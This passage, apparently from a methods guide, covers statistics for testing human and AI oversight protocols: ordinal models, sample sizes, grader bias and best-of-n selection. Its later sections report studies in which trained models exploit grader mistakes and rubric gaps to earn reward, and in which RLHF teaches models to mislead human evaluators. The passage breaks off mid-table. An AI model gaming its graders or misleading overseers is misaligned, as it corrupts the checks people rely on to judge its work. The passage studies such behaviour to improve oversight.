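Even a pass mark chosen in good faith is partly arbitrary, so it's worth reporting the results at every possible mark. On a five-point scale, this takes only four rows of a table. Mertens and colleagues did this with their three marks when they measured how quickly AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The decline was similarly gradual at all three, with slopes of −0.27, −0.26 and −0.21. Their main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on what counts as a pass, although the success rates do. If one protocol leads at a mark of 3 and another at a mark of 4, readers need to know that. Another option is to fit an ordinal model, which uses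 all the marks at once.

Another safeguard is to allow a third verdict, "uncertain", for outputs near the pass mark. This also loses less information. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that statistical efficiency rises with the number of groups, and Altman reports that many statisticians prefer at least three. If quality is normally distributed and the differences are small, failing the bottom 27 percent, passing the top 27 percent and calling the rest uncertain keeps 81 percent of the information, compared with 64 percent for a cut at the median.

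The width of the band should depend on how noisy the reference grades are. In the earlier example, one grader's strictness and noise had a combined variance of 0.5, so the average of three graders has a standard error of 0.41 points. To be about 95 percent confident that an output is on the right side of the mark, its average grade must be at least 0.67 points away. If the mark is set at the average quality, 59 percent of outputs fall within that band. With ten graders per output, the band is narrower, but 38 percent of outputs still fall within it.

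Few experiments can afford ten graders for every output, but they can send only the outputs in the band to extra graders. Dropping the ones that remain uncertain would raise nearly every overseer's accuracy, because they are the hardest to judge, and might hide the cases where a protocol helps most. It's better to publish accuracy with and without them, along with the share of outputs in the band. Overseers can have an "uncertain" verdict too, as long as it carries a penalty, such as the price of asking an expert, because otherwise an overseer could avoid every mistake by never deciding.

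## Comparing oversight protocols on graded outcomes

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether overseers write better critiques if they first read an AI critique of the report. Some overseers get the AI critique and others work alone. An expert grades each overseer's critique from 1 to 5 for how well it would protect the hospital. The assisted critiques average 3.20 and the unassisted ones 2.95. That 0.25-point difference could come from the AI critique, from a few unusually good overseers in the assisted group, or from experts who like the way assisted critiques read.

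### Choosing one outcome

The experimenter could also measure how far each overseer's grade for the report is from the reference grade. The two outcomes can conflict, since an overseer can list the right problems and still grade too generously, so the experimenter should name one main outcome before collecting data.

Subtracting the distance from 4 makes higher scores better, so overseer A, who was two points off on the original report, gets 2, and overseer B, who matched the experts, gets 4. But an overseer can be at most two points off on a report that deserves a 3, and up to four points off on one that deserves a 1, so scores depend on the report as well as the overseer. If the reference is an average such as 2.3, the distances are no longer whole grades, and a model for numeric scores is more practical than the ordinal model below.

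### Why 400 critiques can be worth 83

Suppose ten overseers use each protocol and each of them reviews 20 reports, which makes 400 critiques. The grades have a variance of 1, of which 0.2 comes from lasting differences between overseers. An analysis that treats every critique as independent gives the difference between protocols a standard error of

√(2 × 1/200) = 0.10

But each protocol has only ten overseers, so their differences average out over ten people and not over 200 critiques:

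√(2 × (0.2/10 + 0.8/200)) = 0.22

The 95 percent margin of error grows from 0.20 to 0.43 points, so the 0.25-point lead is no longer significant. If the protocols were equal, the first analysis would show a significant difference in about 37 percent of experiments, instead of the intended 5 percent.

A general formula for this inflation is

design effect = 1 + (critiques per overseer − 1) × share of variance due to overseers

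Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 400 critiques give as much information as 83 independent ones.

Repeated reports and graders cause the same problem. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counseling experts rate simulated counseling sessions between AI systems. They collected 162 ratings on each scale, but these covered only 18 sessions, six for each of three versions of the AI counselor. More ratings would have measured those 18 sessions more precisely, but would not have shown how each version does in other sessions. The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to this set of sessions.

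In a better design, all 20 overseers use both protocols, with ten different reports for each protocol. An overseer who always writes good critiques then raises both averages equally, and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.8/200) = 0.09, provided the AI critique helps everyone equally. The experimenter should randomize the order, because overseers who start with the AI critique may learn what to look for and do better when they later work alone.

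### The cumulative link mixed model

Real experiments are rarely this tidy. Some overseers finish fewer reports, and graders overlap unevenly. A cumulative link mixed model handles this and respects the order of the grades without assuming that they are equally far apart:

logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − (β·protocol + u_output + v_overseer + w_grader)

- Y is the grade, and P(Y ≤ k) is the chance of getting grade k or lower. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds.
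- θ_k is the cutpoint between grade k and the next one. Five grades need four cutpoints, which can be any distance apart.
- "Protocol" is 1 for the assisted overseers and 0 for the others.
- β is the effect of the protocol. Because of the minus sign, a positive β makes low grades less likely.
- u_output is how easy the report is to critique well.
- v_overseer is how good the overseer is under either protocol.
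- w_grader is how lenient the expert is.

The last three are random effects. The model treats these reports, overseers and graders as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. The many-facet Rasch model used earlier to correct for strictness is closely related, but it compares neighboring grades instead of splitting the scale in two at each cutpoint. If several experts grade the same critique, the model also needs a random effect for the critique, because those grades all depend on the critique's quality.

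As written, the model assumes that the AI critique helps every overseer equally. A random slope drops this assumption by giving each overseer a personal effect, β + s_overseer. Suppose β is 0.405 and the personal effects have a standard deviation of 0.6. About a quarter of overseers would then do worse with the AI critique, which the hospital would want to know. With 20 overseers, the standard error of β also can't fall below 0.6/√20 = 0.13, however many critiques each one writes. Reports and graders can have random slopes too. In the notation of the R package *ordinal*, a model with slopes for overseers is

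grade ~ protocol + (1 + protocol | overseer) + (1 | report) + (1 | grader)

In *CAFE*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) built software that fits a simpler model of this kind to graded AI answers. They tested 18 versions of a question-answering system on the same 50 questions, with grades from 0 to 2. One setting was designed to do nothing, and the analysis correctly found no effect for it. When they shuffled the grades 500 times, the software reported significant effects 4.9 percent of the time, very close to the intended 5 percent. However, shuffling individual grades removes any similarity between answers to the same question, so this check can't show that the analysis handles repeated questions properly. In an oversight experiment, it would be better to shuffle the protocol labels the way they were originally randomized and keep each overseer's critiques together.

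The software also warned that it could hardly estimate the variation between questions and that the p-values might be unstable. Such warnings are common when a study has few overseers or graders. Lukassen and colleagues plan to add Bayesian models, for which Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial. If every overseer used both protocols, a simpler fallback is to calculate each person's average gain and run a t-test on the 20 averages.

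### What it means for the odds to rise by half

If β is 0.405, the odds of a higher grade are e^0.405 = 1.5 times as high with the AI critique. Dividing the unassisted odds of being at or below each cutpoint by 1.5 gives the assisted odds, which can then be converted to probabilities. For example, 35 percent of unassisted critiques get a 1 or a 2. The odds of those grades are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 without assistance and 0.54/1.5 = 0.36 with it, which is a probability of 26.4 percent. Subtracting each cutpoint's probability from the next one's gives the share of each grade.

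| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI critique | 10.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 2.95 |
| With AI critique | 6.9% | 19.5% | 34.5% | 24.8% | 14.3% | 3.20 |

Readers easily mistake odds for probabilities, a problem that a table of grades avoids. The odds of a 4 or 5 rise by half, but the probability rises from 30 to 39 percent, an increase of less than a third. Syiem and Velloso (2026) make this mistake in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, a paper that teaches these models, when they suggest reporting an odds ratio of 0.303 as "70% less likely". If the original probability were 50 percent, that odds ratio would lower it to 23 percent, a drop of a little over half.

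These percentages are for an average report, overseer and grader. Odds ratios shrink toward 1 when one pools easy and hard reports, or good and bad overseers. If the random effects have a combined variance of 1, an odds ratio of 1.5 becomes about 1.42 in the pooled grades. The experimenter can get percentages for the whole set by simulating many combinations of random effects, calculating the share of each grade for each one, and averaging the results.

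### The dispute over treating grades as plain numbers

Most researchers average the grades instead. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked in three psychology journals at articles that mentioned "Likert" scales, on which people choose from a few ordered answers. Every article that analyzed ordinal data treated it as plain numbers. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a survey of research on generated text in which 31 of 38 papers interpreted such ratings as evenly spaced and only one justified this.

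Liddell and Kruschke show that averaging grades can produce false alarms, missed effects and even reversals, where the group with the higher underlying mean gets the lower average grade. In an invented example of a reversal, experts round a critique's underlying quality to the nearest grade, but can't give more than a 5 or less than a 1.

| | Mean underlying quality | Standard deviation | Average grade | Graded 1 or 2 |
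|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.57 | 0% |
| Protocol B | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 | 11% |

Protocol B has the higher underlying mean because some of its critiques are far better than a 5 requires, but those critiques still receive only a 5. The average grade is misleading if the hospital values that extra quality, but it correctly ranks protocol A higher if a critique good enough for a 5 already does everything the hospital needs.

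A basic ordinal model would also rank protocol A higher, because it assumes that both protocols have the same spread. Under that assumption, the better protocol has a higher pass rate at every mark, so averages can't reverse the order. Guarding against reversals requires a model that also estimates each protocol's spread, an extension that Syiem and Velloso describe.

Howcroft and Rieser object to averages on grounds of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (2021), they fitted ordinal models to real ratings of AI-generated text and used the results to simulate experiments with known differences between two systems. The ordinal mixed model always detected the difference more often than a mixed model that treated the ratings as plain numbers. It did about as well with 50 items as the other model did with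 100. The advantage was largest for small differences and noisy ratings.

The apparent doubling in the value of each rating probably overstates the usual benefit of switching to an ordinal analysis. An ordinal model generated the data, which favors the ordinal analysis. The two analyses also calculated p-values differently, and the simulated differences were all real, so the power curves can't show whether the ordinal model raises more false alarms. When five grades are equally common and the rows are independent, both kinds of analysis need almost the same number of outputs.

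Syiem and Velloso (2026) argue for ordinal regression. They found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data, in 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, assumed meaningful distances between grades. These included many tests that researchers use to avoid strong assumptions. They then reanalyzed a virtual-reality training study that had found no differences in workload between four ways of learning. The ordinal models found significant differences on two of nine workload questions.

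That reanalysis is weak evidence. With three comparisons on each of nine questions, one or two would reach significance by chance. A rank-based test that doesn't assume equal steps also found no significant difference on one of the two questions.

The best direct comparison on real ratings is *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), in which 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, gave 4,832 ratings of television captions on seven-point scales. The researchers ran their three main analyses with both a mixed model that treats ratings as plain numbers and an ordinal mixed model. The two models led to the same conclusion for 12 of the 13 effects tested. The exception was whether the combined effect of caption source and delay differed with people's hearing. The p-value for that effect was 0.056 with plain numbers and 0.018 with the ordinal model, which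 is evidence of similar strength even though only the second value is below the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The main effects in the captioning study were large, and fewer than 21 percent of quality ratings were at either end of the scale in any condition. A small experiment where most critiques get a 5 could have different results. It therefore makes sense to base the main claim on the ordinal model and report the average grades beside it. If the two disagree, the full distribution of grades will usually show why.

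### When a protocol prevents disasters but doesn't improve good work

The basic model has a single β, so it assumes that the protocol multiplies the odds equally at every cutpoint. This proportional odds assumption is a poor fit for a protocol that mainly prevents bad failures, such as an AI critique that stops overseers from missing obvious problems but doesn't help the ones who already do well.

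| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI critique | 10% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| With AI critique | 3% | 15% | 52% | 20% | 10% |

| | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The basic model would summarize these grades with an odds ratio of about 1.5, the same as in the earlier example. It would predict that about a quarter of unassisted critiques and a third of assisted ones get a 4 or 5, when the actual share is 30 percent for both. It would also predict that the AI critique cuts the share of 1s from about 8 to 5 percent, when the actual fall is from 10 to 3. The hospital would conclude that the AI critique helps a little across the scale and would underestimate its value in preventing disasters.

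Dark, Bolland and Whitehead (2003), in *Statistical methods for ordered categorical data based on a constrained odds model*, call the validity of the proportional odds model questionable for many clinical trials. One solution is a partial proportional odds model, which replaces β with a separate β_k at each cutpoint. Syiem and Velloso also mention the Brant test, which checks whether the effects differ between cutpoints. With few outputs, the test can easily miss an important difference, so the experimenter should report the odds ratio at every cutpoint whatever the test result. If the protocol is meant to prevent disasters, the effect at the lowest cutpoint should be the main outcome from the start.

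### How many outputs the experiment needs

John Whitehead published the standard sample-size formula for proportional odds in 1993. With equal numbers under each protocol, the total is

N = 12 × (z_α + z_power)² / ((ln OR)² × (1 − Σp_k³))

OR is the odds ratio the experimenter wants to be able to detect, and p_k is the expected share of outputs with grade k, averaged over the two protocols. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z_α is 1.96, and for 80 percent power, z_power is 0.84. If the odds ratio is 1.5 and the five grades are equally common,

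N = 12 × 7.85 / (0.164 × 0.96) = 597

The experiment therefore needs about 600 independent outputs, 300 for each protocol. Reducing the grades to pass or fail at a mark of 3 would raise the total to about 800. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Odds ratio | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in total | 1,970 | 597 | 204 | 81 |

The number of outputs needed also depends on how the grades are spread. If 80 percent of outputs get the same grade and the rest are split evenly among the other grades, detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 takes 1,175 outputs. If a five-point scale's grades are already used about equally, adding more levels reduces the number needed by at most 4 percent.

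Few evaluations are this large. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined rating experiments from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 69 percent used 100 items or fewer. With 100 outputs per protocol and the assumptions above, an experiment would detect an odds ratio of 1.5 only 37 percent of the time. Small differences can be impractical to detect. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites an estimate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point translation scale takes 10,000 perfect judgments.

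Whitehead's formula assumes independent outputs. If each protocol had its own group of overseers, and each overseer reviewed 20 reports, the design effect of 4.8 would raise the 600 to almost 2,900. For more complicated designs, the experimenter can simulate grades from the planned model, analyze them as planned, and repeat this several hundred times. The power is the share of repetitions that give a significant result. University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* does this for a medical example and gets a power of 0.92 from 500 simulated data sets, close to the formula's 0.90. If the experimenter expects the proportional odds assumption to fail, *artcat* (White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues, 2023), a command for the statistics program Stata, accepts a different effect at each grade.

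Pairing reduces the number of critiques needed. In a paired design, one overseer reviews a report with the AI critique and another reviews the same report without it, so the report's difficulty cancels out. Extra graders help by averaging out noise. Suppose the variance of the grades is 0.3 for differences between reports, 0.2 for other real differences between critiques, and 0.5 for grader noise. Treating grades as numbers, the critiques needed are roughly

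600 × (0.3 if unpaired + 0.2 + 0.5 / graders per critique)

| Design | Reports | Critiques | Expert gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reports, one grader | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Different reports, three graders | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Same reports, one grader | 210 | 420 | 420 |
| Same reports, three graders | 110 | 220 | 660 |

Pairing reduces the number of reports needed, as well as overseer time and expert time. Adding graders also reduces the number of reports and overseer time, but it requires more expert time. If expert time is the scarcest resource, the best plan is to pair the reports and use one grader per critique, with enough overlap between graders to estimate how strict each one is.

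### Grader noise and grader bias

More data will make up for experts who grade erratically, but not for experts who prefer the style of one protocol.

Suppose the two protocols are equally good, but experts give assisted critiques an extra 0.2 points because they are longer. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the experimenter would find a significant advantage for the assisted critiques 69 percent of the time with 600 critiques, and almost every time with 2,400.

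Like the Rasch model, the mixed model can't remove a bias that all the experts share. A random slope accounts for differences in how much the experts favor one protocol, but the preference they share becomes part of the estimate of β.

Automated graders can also score some systems more leniently than others. Kiuchi and colleagues compared their experts' scores with those of four AI graders, and on four of five scales the gap depended on which version of the AI counselor was being graded. On partnership with the client, GPT-5.5 gave significantly higher scores than the experts did to both versions with a detailed procedural prompt, but not to the version with a minimal prompt. Relying on GPT-5.5 alone would probably have exaggerated how much the detailed prompt improved partnership. On encouraging clients to talk about change, GPT-5.5's scores were more generous to the minimal version, so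 relying on them would have understated the improvement.

Hiding the protocol's name is necessary but may not be enough. The experts in that study saw the three versions labeled Moon, Star and Sun, and each label always referred to the same version. An expert who liked Moon in one set of sessions could carry that impression into the next. New random labels for each set would prevent this.

Graders may also recognize a protocol by its style, or respond to the style without recognizing the protocol. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), AI answers were longer and more positive than therapists' answers, and raters scored them higher for clarity, support and respect. Yet neither the public nor the therapists were particularly good at telling which answers came from AI. The ratings may reflect better answers, more appealing style or both, and this design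 can't separate them. Graders' failure to guess the source therefore doesn't rule out an effect of style.

Wang and colleagues asked for these guesses only after people had finished all their ratings, a good order to copy. An experimenter can also reduce differences in style before grading by setting one length limit for both protocols or having a fixed model rewrite every critique as a plain list of claims. If a model rewrites the critiques, someone has to check that it didn't add, drop or improve any claims.

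Correcting for length in the statistical model is riskier. Assisted critiques may be longer because they report more real defects, and the correction would then remove part of the protocol's true benefit. A more direct test is to pad some unassisted critiques to the length of assisted ones without adding content, and give the two versions to different experts. If the padded versions score 0.2 points higher, length alone could explain most of a 0.25-point lead. The test needs a fair number of critiques, since 100 critiques graded in both versions still leave a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way when the grader noise variance is 0.5.

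### What to register in advance

Graded experiments allow many reasonable analyses, so a researcher who tries several can usually find one that favors a preferred protocol. Registering the plan publicly before the experiment makes later changes visible. Kiuchi and colleagues registered three hypotheses and their main models, and identified the analyses they added after a first look at the results. A registration for the hospital experiment should state:

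- **The claim.** Name the two protocols, the main outcome and the population of reports and overseers to which the result should apply.
- **The smallest difference worth detecting.** Give it as an odds ratio and as a table of expected grades, so that the hospital can judge whether it matters.
- **The assignment.** Explain how reports, overseers and graders will get their protocols, who will use both, and how the order will vary.
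- **The sample size.** Give the assumed spread of grades and the assumed variances, the simulation or formula, and the rule for stopping.
- **The model.** Write out the full formula with its random slopes, and name the fallback if the software can't fit it.
- **The treatment of proportional odds.** Promise the odds ratio at every cutpoint, and say which cutpoint counts as a disaster.
- **The protection against bias.** Describe the labels, the length limit, any rewriting, the padding test, and the version and prompt of any automated grader.
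- **Missing and disputed grades.** Say which critiques the analysis will exclude, and when a third expert will step in.
- **Other comparisons.** List the secondary outcomes and the correction for testing several of them.
- **Checks on the result.** Include the analysis with grades as plain numbers, and a repeat of the main analysis that leaves out each overseer and each grader in turn.

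## Testing the overseer on the outputs it scores highest

Suppose the AI system writes 16 reports on the hospital's question instead of one. An overseer scores them all, and the hospital uses the report with the highest score. This is called best-of-n selection, with n = 16. The overseer can misjudge the other 15 reports without harm, as long as the best report still gets the highest score. Reinforcement learning on an overseer's scores has a similar effect. It makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the model learns to write whatever the overseer scores highest.

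Average agreement with experts counts a mistake about two useless reports as heavily as a mistake about the two best. Suppose two overseers rank ten reports, where 10 is the best.

| Experts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer F | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Overseer G | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

F and G each put 42 of the 45 pairs in the right order, so each has a Kendall's tau of (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. But F picks the best report and G picks the third best.

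### How much selection gains

Suppose quality and the overseer's scores are both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Then

quality = ρ × score + remainder

The remainder averages zero whatever the score is. Picking the highest of n scores gives a large score but has no effect on the average remainder, so

expected quality of the chosen output = ρ × expected highest of n scores

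| Outputs to choose from | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | Perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 2.51 |

An overseer whose errors vary about as much as quality does has a ρ of 0.7. Given 100 outputs, it does about as well as a perfect overseer given 16.

The formula also means that ρ is the share of the possible gain that the overseer captures. Landesberg measured this share, called recovery, for five AI judges choosing among four chatbot answers to each of about 500 prompts.

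| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the correlation within prompts, as the formula predicts, and well below the correlation across all answers. Recalibrating the judges' scores raised the correlation across all answers by about 23 percent on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because it hardly altered which answer ranked first.

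The choice of test outputs also affects the result. In Landesberg's main test, with 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 21 percent of the possible gain. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised this to 67 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart. In a pilot where all the answers to a prompt came from one model, recovery was 2 percent, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the figure is very imprecise, but best-of-n is most commonly used to choose among answers from one model.

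The best evidence for average accuracy comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). *RewardBench 2* tested reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and then supply the scores for training. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. This is strong evidence that a benchmark can predict how useful an overseer will be for selection. But picking the best of four already tests the top of the range, and including very weak reward models among the 113 makes a high correlation easier to get.

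The benchmark predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained one model with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the trained model had different starting points, even if the reward model had a top score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

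### When rare errors cancel the gain

The formula above assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one report in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the top score whatever its quality, such as an impressive accuracy figure caused by a leak. The flawed reports are of average quality, and the overseer has a ρ of 0.7 on the rest.

| Reports to choose from | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Expected quality without such flaws | Expected quality with them |
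|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.27 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.70 | 0.00 |

An experimenter who tested selection from 16 reports would hardly notice the problem. With 10,000 reports, the hospital would do no better than choosing at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as true quality plus an independent error, and proves two general results about the average quality of outputs scoring above a cutoff as the cutoff rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, this average falls back towards the average for all outputs. A very high score then almost always comes from a very large error. If the error has a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit,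 the average quality above the cutoff grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Both results assume that errors are independent of quality, and they expect that assumption to fail in practice. A five-point scale also rules out infinite errors, but the flaw in the example is still a problem if it earns a 5.

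*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a gain followed by a loss is common in training too. It also notes that stopping early to avoid the loss can give up real improvement.

### Which mistakes matter in training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much errors at each level of quality matter in training. They start from the standard formula for the best result that training can reach:

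new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training boosts an output that scores 1.0 about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.7, so a scoring mistake near the top of the range has far more influence than one near the bottom.

Measure quality as a percentile among the original model's outputs. The paper's formula then gives these averages for overseers that resemble F and G.

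| Average quality after training | Gentle (β = 0.5) | Strong (β = 0.1) | Very strong (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect overseer | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst 30% in reverse order | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best 30% in reverse order | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Reversing the order in which the overseer ranks the worst outputs does almost no harm. Reversing the order of the best ones also does little harm under gentle training, but quality starts to fall under very strong training, so a short trial could easily miss the problem.

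The paper also finds that an overseer who ranks only the top tenth of outputs correctly can come close to a perfect one. In this model, however, the overseer never confuses the top tenth with the rest. A real overseer might rank the ten best reports perfectly and still score a leaking report above all of them. An experimenter therefore needs to check both the outputs that the overseer scores highest and those that experts consider best.

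The researchers tested the theory with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for medical and financial questions, among others. They improved some rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 pairs of answers and asking how the two answers in each pair differed. The pairs came from either a fairly good model or a very good one. They then trained a small model with each kind of rubric and measured how often its answers beat those of a stronger version of the same model.

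| Rubric | Accuracy on weaker answers | Accuracy on stronger answers | Wins, medical | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Improved with one good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Improved with one very good pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Improved with four very good pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| The same, with more varied answers | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

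Accuracy is the share of pairs that the rubric put in the right order. Ties count as wrong, so a rubric with accuracy below 50 percent isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The rubric improved with a good pair was more accurate on weaker answers, but the one improved with a very good pair was more accurate on stronger answers and trained a better model. In the last two rows, however, the rubric that trained the best model was slightly less accurate on stronger answers.

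GPT-4.1 also supplied the ground truth and judged the wins, which favors rubrics that match its own preferences. But scores on HealthBench's physician-written criteria rose too, from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the last kind.

### More useful scores that are no more accurate

Measuring accuracy also may not show whether an overseer's scores distinguish between outputs at all. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had AI judges check medical and scientific answers against rubrics, either with true/false verdicts on each criterion or with ratings from 0 to 10. They trained two small models on two judges' scores and evaluated them on four tests, for 16 comparisons between verdicts and ratings. Ratings produced the better model in ten.

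The judges' ratings were not consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training on ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings agreed less often with the reference labels in all four settings where the researchers checked. Ratings probably worked better because they produced fewer ties. The model learns from differences between the scores of eight answers to the same question, so it learns nothing from a question when all eight get the same score.

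Ten out of 16 is weak evidence that ratings are better in general. Coin flips would give ten or more about 23 percent of the time, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Accuracy and usefulness also agreed elsewhere in the study. For example, judging all the criteria in one request usually lowered accuracy and usually trained a worse model. Experimenters should still report how often an overseer gives tied scores to outputs for the same request, because yes/no criteria may improve agreement with experts but produce more ties.

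The same study tested best-of-n selection. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 points with 40. This 2.2-fold increase is close to the 2.1-fold increase predicted by the formula for normal errors, so the study found no sign of selection failing within this range. However, the final grader also scored answers by rubric, so the test couldn't detect anything the rubrics left out.

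### Earning points without improving

A model in training can exploit a grader's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of exploitation separately. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using scores from either a weak AI grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then used three leading models as a reference panel.

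To measure exploited mistakes, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the last check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = points for new credits that the panel rejects / points for all new credits

| Grader during training | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
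|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training, about two-thirds of the weak grader's new credits were wrong, even though its 83 percent agreement may look adequate. That share had risen from 39 percent, and the rise is better evidence than the level because new credits naturally include more mistakes than old ones. Most of the mistakes were ordinary, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion or crediting something the answer only implied. In the hospital example, a grader might see that the report mentions a test set and conclude that the test was sound.

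The stronger grader didn't solve the second problem. Criteria for things that should be present carried 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, and after training, answers met 42.5 percent of these criteria, up from 27.6 percent. The share met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent, for criteria about things that should be absent or that required checking whether a claim was true. The three panel members preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

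This result shows that rubric scores and overall judgments can move in opposite directions. As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the shortage of negative criteria caused this. The judges were all models, and doctors might penalize the extra length less.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a remedy called ProRubric. Adding up points lets a model make up for a missed diagnosis with easy advice about rest and fluids. ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives points for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. It works like the gates used for critical defects, but a failure removes only that group's points.

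The researchers compared the methods on HealthBench. They measured coverage using the criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness using a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovers more than a third of the lost appropriateness, but the trained model still scores far below the untrained one. An experimenter who reported only coverage would count both kinds of training as successes.

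Another approach is to update the rubric as the model changes. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria, so updating the criteria is a natural response. They warn that updating can also create feedback loops and let the criteria drift.

Some of these problems are visible before training. ProRubric edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the ordinary rubric scores changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The same test would be easy to run on overseers. An experimenter could add an empty but technical-sounding paragraph to a hospital report and check that the score doesn't rise, or remove the report's main warning and check that the score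 falls.

### Why the test needs outputs from the trained model

An overseer's error rate depends on the outputs as well as the overseer, and training changes the outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human overseers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, with scores that imitated human approval. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, with up to three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

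| Task | Source of the training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
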